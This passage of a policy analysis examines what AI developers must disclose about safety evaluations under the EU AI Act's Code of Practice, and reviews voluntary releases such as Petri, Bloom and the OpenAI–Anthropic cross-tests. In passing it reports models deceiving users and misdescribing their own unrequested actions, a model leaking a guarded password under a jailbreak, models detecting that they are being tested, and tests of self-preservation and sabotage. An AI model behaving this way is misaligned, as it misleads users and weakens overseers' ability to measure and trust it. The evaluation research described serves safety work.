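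Delayed release works well against leaks but badly against misuse. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the usefulness of a question is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where *θ* is its difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have been able to prepare for it. The function φ is highest when a question is about as hard as the best models can manage. Publishing such a question raises *z* and destroys a good measurement. Once the models have moved well past it, φ is close to zero and publication costs almost nothing. The old test may still be useful to a small developer whose model is a year or two behind.

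A working attack can cause harm even after evaluators retire it from a test, particularly if people still use older models. MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

MLCommons also decided what to publish separately for each type of hazard. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it doesn't expect ever to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the systems. But child-safety experts advised that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. It plans to publish these once it can give margins of error that include its judge's mistakes. This approach is slower than a general rule for or against openness, but it takes account of who would use the results.

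### Open model weights

Open weights make outside testing much easier. Testers can run private questions on their own machines without showing them to the developer, and train the model further to draw out its abilities. Open weights also make it harder for a developer to block an unwelcome result. All eight systems in the jailbreak benchmark had open weights. Under MLCommons' policy, their developers could have stopped publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences or terms did.

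Releasing weights and releasing evaluations are separate decisions, and a company can do either without the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that developers can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model through an API, and that such models tend to be the easiest for others to modify. A published scoring program creates neither problem, so objections to open weights don't automatically apply to open evaluations.

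## What the Code in force requires providers to disclose, and to whom

The final Code lets a company keep its evaluation tools private, but a company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must still disclose a good deal about its tests, and how much depends on the recipient. Suppose the developer in the invented cyberattack example has signed the chapter and is about to release its model. It tested two versions on the 40 networks. Human professionals got the protected file on 30 networks, the version without safeguards on 12, and the version meant for customers, which refuses many harmful requests, on three.

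### The AI Office

The developer reports its results to the AI Office in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report has to contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so the developer can't report only some of those results. The developer also has to describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. Where possible, it compares the scores with human performance and across model versions and test settings.

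The developer initially decides which evaluations are relevant. It could reasonably leave out a trial run that a software bug had spoiled, but it could also leave out an embarrassing result by calling it a trial run. The AI Office could object only if it learned that the run had taken place.

As a partial check, Samwald and colleagues also required the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the cyberattack test, a sample would be the transcript of one attempt. If the model succeeded in 24 of its 400 attempts, five random transcripts would have a 73% chance of including no successes. The AI Office would need 46 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

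The developer must also add any transcripts that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk, which would surely include some of the 24 successes. The AI Office can later ask for a "sufficiently large number" of random samples.

Measure 7.4 adds the reports of outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The developer doesn't have to endorse these reports, but it must explain why it chose its evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code allowed that.

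The AI Office doesn't automatically receive the 40 networks, the scoring program or the elicitation software, because Measure 7.3 requires only descriptions of them. The developer might hand them over to show that others can reproduce its results, but it can show this in other ways.

Descriptions from different companies may also be hard to compare. The Code requires each company to explain how it scored a test, but it doesn't require companies to score the same test in the same way. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that methods, human baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. It adds that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public release, and have covered other settings, such as special access for trusted users, less consistently.

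The chapter sets these deadlines:

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework, unredacted | Within five business days of the company's internal approval |
| The Model Report | By the time the model reaches the market |
| An interim report, if the full one will be late | Without delay, with the full report following up to 15 business days late |
| An updated Model Report | Within five business days of internal approval |
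| A regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Detailed records of evaluations and safeguards | On request |

The Model Report must also be unredacted unless national security laws require redactions. If the company plans a change to the model that requires updating the report, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

The interim report is a significant concession. A company can use it only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The report must include the company's reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but not the evaluation results listed in Measure 7.3. People could therefore use the model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the score of 12 out of 40, unless the company mentioned it when justifying the release.

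Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep more detailed records than they submit, including a description of their evaluations, results and strategies. They must keep these for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must also keep track of their key decisions on risk and be able to justify their choice of methods, although the ten-year rule doesn't clearly apply to this second group. The AI Office may request information from providers, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

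Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that safety testing involves judgements, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, as well as findings. She writes that nobody compels providers to disclose these judgements as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. Her criticism is too strong for signatories, since Measure 10.1 covers "key decisions" in risk assessment. But the AI Office sees those decisions only if it asks for them, and the public has no right to see them. If the developer stopped at ten attempts per network because an eleventh would have cost too much, an outsider would probably never find out.

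### External evaluators before release

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test the model as part of that assessment, in addition to the signatory's own staff. A signatory can go without external evaluators if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

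Evaluators need expertise in the risk at issue, experience in testing models and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The experts suggested clarifying, among other things, how to judge financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Financial independence is hard to define when a company pays for its own evaluation, because a small evaluator with one large client could lose most of its income by displeasing that client.

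The company must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, this access can include the model version with the fewest safeguards, the model's step-by-step reasoning and the internal signals it produces. The chapter gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

The information to be supplied "as appropriate" also includes test sets and past evaluation results. This is the closest the final Code comes to requiring a company to hand over its test materials. An external team could receive the 40 networks along with the company's score of 12, rerun the test and find out whether better elicitation would raise the score. But the company could argue, often with good reason, that the team should build its own networks because that would be a more independent check.

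In return, the provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. This reduces the risk that the provider will learn the questions in a private test.

The chapter is less clear about publication. External evaluators control the publication of their findings, but only within existing confidentiality obligations. An agreement signed before the test could therefore restrict what they publish, and Appendix 3.5 sets no time limit on such a restriction.

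### External evaluators after release

Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. To help with this, they must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get any available record of the model's reasoning. Companies can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by letting evaluators download the weights.

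Companies choose the evaluators but have to publish the criteria they use to assess applications. They can set stricter criteria for access to the version with fewer safeguards. The chapter doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or require companies to publish how many they reject.

The measure forbids legal or technical retaliation for testing a model or publishing the findings. A company couldn't sue a university team for showing that its model breaks into networks, or close the team's account. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

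- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- misuse confidential user data
- use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days from the day the company learns of the findings.

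Suppose the university team gets the file on 20 networks by giving the model better instructions. The company would have six weeks to strengthen its safeguards before the team could publish. It could ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when the findings contain a working attack that would materially increase the risk, but not simply because 20 looks worse than 12.

This limit appears in the measure on monitoring after release, so it doesn't clearly protect evaluators who test a model beforehand. The gap is serious because people deciding whether to use a new model would benefit most from results published at launch.

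Some evaluators want stronger terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading developers to let independent organisations work inside them. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. They would ban any payment that depends on the findings and any other significant business with the developer.

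The AI Office has not settled how such arrangements should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. The questions include when a provider might redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should indicate what is missing.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A company can avoid much of this outside scrutiny if it can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, the earlier model qualifies as a reference if it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also qualify without that assessment. In either case, the company must know the earlier model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

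The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk.

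For example, the developer might later release a cheaper model that scores slightly lower on every relevant benchmark. The developer wouldn't need external evaluators for the cyberattack risk, before or after release, but would still have to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the exemption applied.

The exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on a weaker copy of a model they have already tested. It is riskier when the benchmarks miss something, since a smaller model may answer fewer questions about hacking but follow a long plan more reliably. The company has to allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out everything it skipped, and the new model can stay on the market in the meantime.

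### The public

Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports. A Model Report's summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a "high level". Companies can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer could probably write that its model can break into some small company networks but that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It's not clear that it would have to publish the figures of 12 and three or the human score of 30.

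The duty to publish also applies only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Henry Papadatos's *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says companies "must" publish but omits this condition, which could matter a great deal.

A company could argue that publication is hardly ever necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report and can use it to assess the risk. Under this reading, the public would receive very little.

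The exemption in the same measure counts against this reading. It makes publication unnecessary for similarly safe models, which would have little point if publication were unnecessary for most models anyway. Outside researchers also contribute to the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires, and they can hardly check a company's conclusions without knowing them. The more natural reading is that a new, more capable model normally needs a public summary, and "insofar" limits how much the summary has to contain.

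Under this condition, a company can still delay or shorten a summary and defend its decision later. Readers may learn more from external evaluators, who can publish actual scores once any delay has passed. Measure 3.5 lists public leaderboards and community-driven evaluations among the monitoring methods that companies must consider, but they can choose other methods.

### Companies that build on the model

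The Code's Transparency chapter covers what businesses that build products on a model must be told. A signatory must give them the parts of its documentation intended for them and publish contact details for requesting more. It must keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market.

The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the chapter marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses building on the model. Those businesses receive information about the model's intended uses, the hardware and software it needs, the inputs and outputs it can handle and, in broad terms, where its training data came from. The form has no item for the results of safety evaluations. Evaluation code appears only as an example of extra materials, which providers need to list only if they have made them available.

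This omission also affects what regulators see, because a provider could complete the form without entering a score, even though Article 53 requires every provider to document its evaluation results. Measure 10.1 covers the missing information for models with systemic risk. Providers of less capable models would have to add it themselves, since completing the form may not be enough to comply with Article 53.

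A business can request further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act. Under the chapter published by the European Commission, the provider must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but can still protect its trade secrets. For example, a company building an automated tool for repairing networks might reasonably ask how often the model breaks into them. The provider would have trouble refusing to answer at all, but it could probably give a general answer without disclosing the networks used in testing or its elicitation methods.

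Measure 5.1 requires companies to put appropriate safeguards in place, and one of its eight examples is "offering tools for other actors to use" to mitigate the model's risks. A company could, for instance, give its customers a filter that blocks requests to attack a network. But this is only an example, and a company that relies on other safeguards does not have to offer tools. The example also concerns tools for reducing risk, which may not include tools for measuring it. Customers could use a small version of the cyberattack test to find out whether their product was dangerous, but the test would not make the product safer.

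### Other developers

No measure requires a signatory to share evaluation results, methods or tools with another developer. Recital (e) only recognises the advantages of sharing them. A rival of the developer in the example has no right to the networks, the scoring program or the score, and has to rely on whatever the developer or its evaluators publish.

Some information could reach a provider's rivals through the AI Office. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them when they list possible risks. The AI Office could therefore warn every signatory about a type of attack it had seen in several Model Reports, as long as it respected the companies' trade secrets.

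Signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The European Commission describes the taskforce as a way to apply the Code coherently. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the July 2026 meeting covered how data on real-world use can complement tests done before release. It also covered clauses that might let a company go further than it otherwise would because a competitor had released an unsafe system. The taskforce would be a convenient place to compare evaluation methods, but the Code doesn't require signatories to share theirs there.

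The exemption for similarly safe models gives developers a small reason to cooperate. The reference model can belong to another company if the signatory has all the information needed to assess it fully, including its weights. A developer that released its weights and shared detailed test results could save others some work. The developers of the most capable closed models are unlikely to give rivals that much information.

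### Can an unpublished method set the standard?

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 sets the same standard for elicitation. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, which is whatever providers accept as best, so each provider's obligations depend partly on what a few competitors know and do.

Suppose a rival discovers that a model gets the file on 24 of the 40 kinds of network, instead of 12, if it can keep notes between attempts. The rival uses this method in its own tests and tells only the AI Office. The first developer doesn't know about the method, so it still measures 12.

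A developer does not fall short of best practice by not using a method that only one other provider knows. But a method could become best practice without being published if several large companies shared it privately and adopted it. A newcomer would then have to meet a standard it had no way of discovering.

The state of the art is a harder case because its definition doesn't mention acceptance. A secret method could literally be at the "forefront" of technology. The second draft's definition mentioned methods that companies use internally, but the final one neither mentions nor excludes them.

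It would be unreasonable to fault a company for not using a method it could not have discovered. Measure 7.6 also suggests a narrower reading. It requires a company to update its Model Report if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, and a material improvement in evaluation methods is one example of such grounds. The first developer cannot have those grounds while its rival keeps the method secret. Once the rival publishes the method, the developer may have to rerun the test and revise its report.

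The rival can't use the same excuse, because it knows about the note-keeping method and could hardly claim state-of-the-art elicitation while leaving out its best technique. The Code can therefore require a company to use an unpublished method it invented without requiring anyone else to use it. If the two models are equally capable, the rival's will look twice as dangerous in its Model Report only because the rival tested it better.

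Only the AI Office is likely to see both reports. It could ask the first developer to justify its elicitation under Measure 10.1, but it couldn't reveal the rival's technique if that was a trade secret. It could instead issue general guidance, since Recital (i) provides that signatories read the chapter together with the AI Office's guidance. A recommendation to let models keep notes during long tests would help everyone, but it might reveal the secret if only one company had been doing this.

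Martino Lena describes the AI Office as enforcing definitions over which it has little power. That is fair for "best practice", but the AI Office has more latitude with "state of the art", because academic researchers and public institutes can advance the state of the art without companies' agreement.

Appendix 3.2 also requires a company's elicitation to at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, regardless of what competitors do. If criminal groups already let their models keep notes, the first developer must do so too. The rule is less useful because companies can't easily learn what criminals do in private.

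Anyone trying to establish what providers accept has to rely largely on public documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from Oxford, matched extracts from the frameworks and model cards of over a dozen companies to the measures in a draft of the Code. This comparison can't include methods that companies use but never mention, and it may give too much weight to companies that write well about their testing.

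CSET judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, so that practice may be a low standard. If CSET is right, the chapter's strictness comes mostly from its specific requirements and its reference to the state of the art, and a definition of best practice based only on what providers already do would have allowed much weaker tests.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of public institutes that includes the EU. The guidance would not count as best practice under the Code until providers accepted it, but it could still form part of the state of the art, which covers governance as well as research. A signatory that ignored it might have to explain why to the AI Office.

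## What developers have shared by choice since 2025

The Code lets developers keep their evaluation tools private, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published several since 2025 and tested each other's models. Most of this work measures how models tend to behave, such as whether they deceive users or help with harmful requests. The two companies have shared much less of what they use to measure dangerous abilities.

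### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because these would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, usually with reasoning switched on, so that the models worked through a problem before answering.

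The companies gave each other access to their models and shared their findings, but they did not share their tests. Each may still have learned something about the other's methods, because a company that serves a model can see the prompts sent to it. OpenAI also included some of its prompts and the models' replies in its report.

| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
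| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without inventing things | The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and invented more |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to pursue a hidden aim | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off |

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3 behaved best, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The other three were more willing to help with misuse. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

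VentureBeat concluded that reasoning models resist jailbreaks and that ordinary chat models are easier to misuse. This fits the general pattern, but in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

The scores are a poor basis for ranking OpenAI and Anthropic. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude may have done well partly because the attacks suited those models better. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes.

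Some transcripts are more informative than the scores. In one, Opus 4 had to guard a password. It recognised the user's message as a trick, worked out that it should return nothing, and then printed the password while explaining its decision. A score would record only a failure, but a developer fixing the problem would want to know that the model had understood the attack.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought shared software and more standardisation would make the next round easier, and suggested that public institutes were well placed to help. It also valued being tested on subjects it had given less attention, such as whistleblowing.

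The results came too late to help anyone decide whether to use the models at launch. OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which was not part of the exercise. A rival might count as an independent external evaluator under the Code, but it is not an ideal one because it could gain customers by finding faults.

### Petri

Two months after the exercise, Anthropic published Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which it had used for part of its testing. The Decoder reported that Petri had already been used in the collaboration with OpenAI and in tests of Claude models. Anthropic built it on Inspect, the British government's open framework, and put the code on GitHub under the MIT licence. Anyone can use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice.

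To use Petri, a researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation in ordinary language. For example, the model under test might find private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the replies of any software the tested model tries to use. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

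Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran all of them on each tested model with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per model. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users more than the others did, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it.

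Anthropic's model tied for first in the company's own test. The mix of judges makes crude favouritism less likely, but Anthropic still chose most of the situations. Outsiders can at least read and rerun the seed instructions.

In the update, Anthropic also tried to stop models from noticing that they were being tested. It rewrote unrealistic seed instructions and added a classifier that prompts the auditor to revise implausible messages. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. Unvoiced suspicion is harder to measure. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities had become easier to miss. A lower score could therefore mean that a model behaved better or that it overlooked the opportunity to act.

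Publishing the seed instructions lets developers train models on them. Anthropic accepted that risk and invited others to contribute more. It kept some of its tools internal, including auditing tools with classifiers that it compares with the new one.

Dish, a later add-on to Petri, makes tests more realistic by using a product's real system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the real software around the model. Developers have both for their own products, but outside testers often have neither. This gives developers a further advantage, even over testers who use the same version of Petri.

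According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic itself has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic wanted people to see the results as neutral, which is difficult when one of the tested companies maintains the test.

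### Bloom

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one particular kind of bad behaviour occurs, whereas Petri looks for many kinds. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. One model analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, another writes situations that might provoke it, a third acts them out with the model under test, and a fourth scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

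The release included the software, a sample configuration and results for 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. Each model had 300 conversations per behaviour, for a total of 19,200 across all models. The main measure was the share of conversations that scored at least 7. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated all four tests in only a few days.

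Bloom also avoids part of the leakage problem because it normally generates new situations on each run. This leaves no fixed list of questions for a model to memorise, although a developer could still train the model on the general pattern.

To check whether Bloom measured anything real, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. That is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

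Two companies using Bloom could report different scores because one chose a worse model to act out the test situations. For one trait, an exaggerated and growing cheerfulness, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about 6 points with most of the models that acted out the situations, but 1 point with GPT-5 in that role.

Gupta and colleagues ask Bloom's users to publish the configuration file with every score. The file records the choice of models, the description of the behaviour and the other settings, so it shows much of how the behaviour was elicited. Bloom's licence does not require a company to publish the file for tests it runs privately. If a company published only the score, readers would have little to compare.

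Anthropic's Bloom is open-source and available on GitHub. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* (2025) reported that early users were studying jailbreaks and whether models recognise when they are being tested.

### OpenAI's classifiers and later tests

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text. A user writes a policy, such as a ban on instructions for breaking into networks, and the model reasons about whether a message violates it. OpenAI used the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and worked with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools. OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner, the internal system it based the models on.

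The classifiers are mainly for filtering what people send to a model and what it replies. They could also grade an evaluation, because a grader does much the same thing when it compares a reply with written criteria. So it is uncertain whether they are evaluation tools in the sense the chairs intended in December 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. EVMbench tests a dangerous ability and includes working tasks. Most of the flaws came from public security audits, so publishing the test probably helped criminals less than publishing newly discovered flaws would have.

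### Would these releases have met the deleted target?

The Code's second draft would have set large companies a target of three new evaluation tools, each shared with at least five other providers or evaluators. August 2025 to July 2026 is a reasonable year to examine because it is the first in which the AI Act's duties applied to these companies. Anthropic publishes a dated list of its research on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

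| Release | Does it count as a new evaluation tool? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Petri, October 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic: Bloom, December 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic: the four tests published with Bloom | Doubtful, since Bloom generated them |
| Anthropic: a copy of a model with a hidden objective, December 2025 | Doubtful, since it tests auditors' skill |
| Anthropic: AuditBench, March 2026, 56 models with hidden behaviours | Doubtful, for the same reason |
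| Anthropic: Petri 2.0 and Petri 3.0, January and May 2026 | Doubtful, since they are updates |
| OpenAI: EVMbench, February 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard, October 2025 | Doubtful, since it is mainly a filter |
| OpenAI: GDPval, September 2025, a test of professional work | Doubtful, since it doesn't measure a systemic risk |

Anthropic has shared two tools that clearly count, one short of the target, or ten if every doubtful item is included. OpenAI has shared one that clearly counts, or three with doubtful items included, though a search of all its public code might find more. These counts exclude the August 2025 exercise because the companies didn't hand over their tools.

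The number of recipients is less clear. Petri has two known outside recipients, the AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, and Bloom's early users are harder to identify. Anthropic might have scored zero if the AI Office had required five named recipients for each tool, but it would have scored between two and ten if the office had counted publication as sharing with everyone.

OpenAI's target might have been zero, the figure for large companies that "substantially" release open-source models. It released two open-weight language models in August 2025 and could have argued that it qualified, even though its most capable models remained closed.

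The target's period also matters. If the target had applied to each model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alone would have required six new tools. Anthropic could have reached six by generating tests with Bloom, which takes a few days' work to produce four. The chairs had feared that companies would game the target, and automated test-writing would have made that much easier than it was when the chairs drafted the target.

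Providers' record of voluntary sharing is better than their objections to the duty might suggest. Anthropic's Petri and Bloom are useful tools that rivals can run without asking permission. The target would probably have changed little for Anthropic, but it could have mattered more for a company that had released nothing.

### How fully developers describe their methods

A company that keeps its tools private can still describe how it used them. For one model from each of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute checked what the developer had reported about elicitation against the requirements in Appendix 3.2 of the Code.

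| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repeated attempts, extra reasoning, tools, supporting software, prompts improved after failures, and a version trained to be helpful without refusing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, supporting software, prompting and a version without refusals, but not always which test used which |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, time limits, tools, supporting software and prompting |
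| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The differences within the top three are important. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 99% chance in 50. Readers can allow for this only if they know the number of attempts.

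In its report on machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind also mentions 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. The model had about 32 hours in total for each set of runs. Publishing this detail is useful and reveals almost nothing about how the company prompts its model.

A company listed as "None mentioned" may still have done careful elicitation without publishing its methods. The Code doesn't require companies to publish them, so the comparison measures voluntary disclosure, and it covers models released in 2025.

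The three companies that reported their methods have all signed the Code. Of the other five, only xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter. The three had been publishing details of their safety tests for some time before the Code existed, so it may not be the reason they reported their methods. Companies that already disclose a lot may have found the Code easier to sign.

Anthropic has also published some of the reasoning behind a safety judgement. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting autonomously in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers could see where outside experts disagreed with the company, which test scores and open tools would not show.

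### The Frontier Model Forum and the Signatory Taskforce

Developers share more sensitive material privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

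The agreement covers information about dangers and does not require members to give one another evaluation software. A member that discovers a new jailbreak could warn the others without sharing the program that found it. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often members share information or how useful it is.

The forum also publishes public technical reports. In 2025 these included guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities and on using outside assessors. Small developers outside the forum can read these reports but do not receive the warnings.

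The AI Office's taskforce for signatories is another possible channel for sharing. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*, reported that membership is optional and that most signatories joined. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum.

According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories at the July 2026 meeting that they should invoke clauses responding to a competitor's unsafe release only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Nobody appears to have exchanged evaluation tools there, but the taskforce gives the AI Office a regular opportunity to organise such exchanges, as the drafters hoped in December 2024.

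### What competition law allows

Competition law may give developers a reason to be careful in such meetings. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Neither law bans technical cooperation in itself.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, focus on commercially sensitive information. The main danger is that exchanging it lets rivals predict one another's behaviour and so compete less hard. Prices, planned capacity and future product features are among the most dangerous subjects. Genuinely public information seldom causes a problem. Cooperation that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of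 them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

The German carmakers' case is a helpful comparison. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission had no objection to some of the companies' technical work, including a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint development of dosing software.

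By analogy, AI developers could probably build a common test for hacking ability. It would be much riskier for them to agree not to make any model safer than the test requires.

American guidance is less complete. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In a separate joint statement from 2014, the agencies advised companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is very different from prices and business plans. A warning about a new jailbreak resembles this information, though the statement was not written with AI models in mind.

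Applied to AI evaluations, the principles on both sides of the Atlantic suggest roughly the following:

| What rivals exchange | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that anyone can download | Very low | Customers and newcomers receive it too |
| Technical details of a jailbreak or attempted theft | Low | They concern a common threat |
| Private test sets and scoring code | Usually low | The risk grows if a group uses them to shut out newcomers |
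| Results for an unreleased model | High | They reveal the abilities of a future product |
| Prices, release dates or planned computing capacity | Very high | Rivals could coordinate their plans |
| A promise not to exceed an agreed level of safety | Very high | It ends competition on safety |

The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the most obvious problem because it covered only models already on sale and the companies published the results. The Frontier Model Forum has a harder task because reporting a dangerous capability is most useful before release, when others still have time to prepare, but a report at that stage also reveals the most about a company's next product. Members could reduce the risk by describing the danger without naming the model or its release date, and by keeping sales staff out of the exchange.

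These limits apply even when the AI Office attends a meeting, because companies can still break competition law when a public authority has encouraged them to talk. Competition law gives the providers who opposed Measure 10.8 a reason to choose carefully what they share, but it is a weak reason to share no tools at all. Open publication would avoid most of the problem.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

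Antitrust became a more pressing worry for developers in September 2026. Several of their leaders had publicly supported slowing down AI development, and on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

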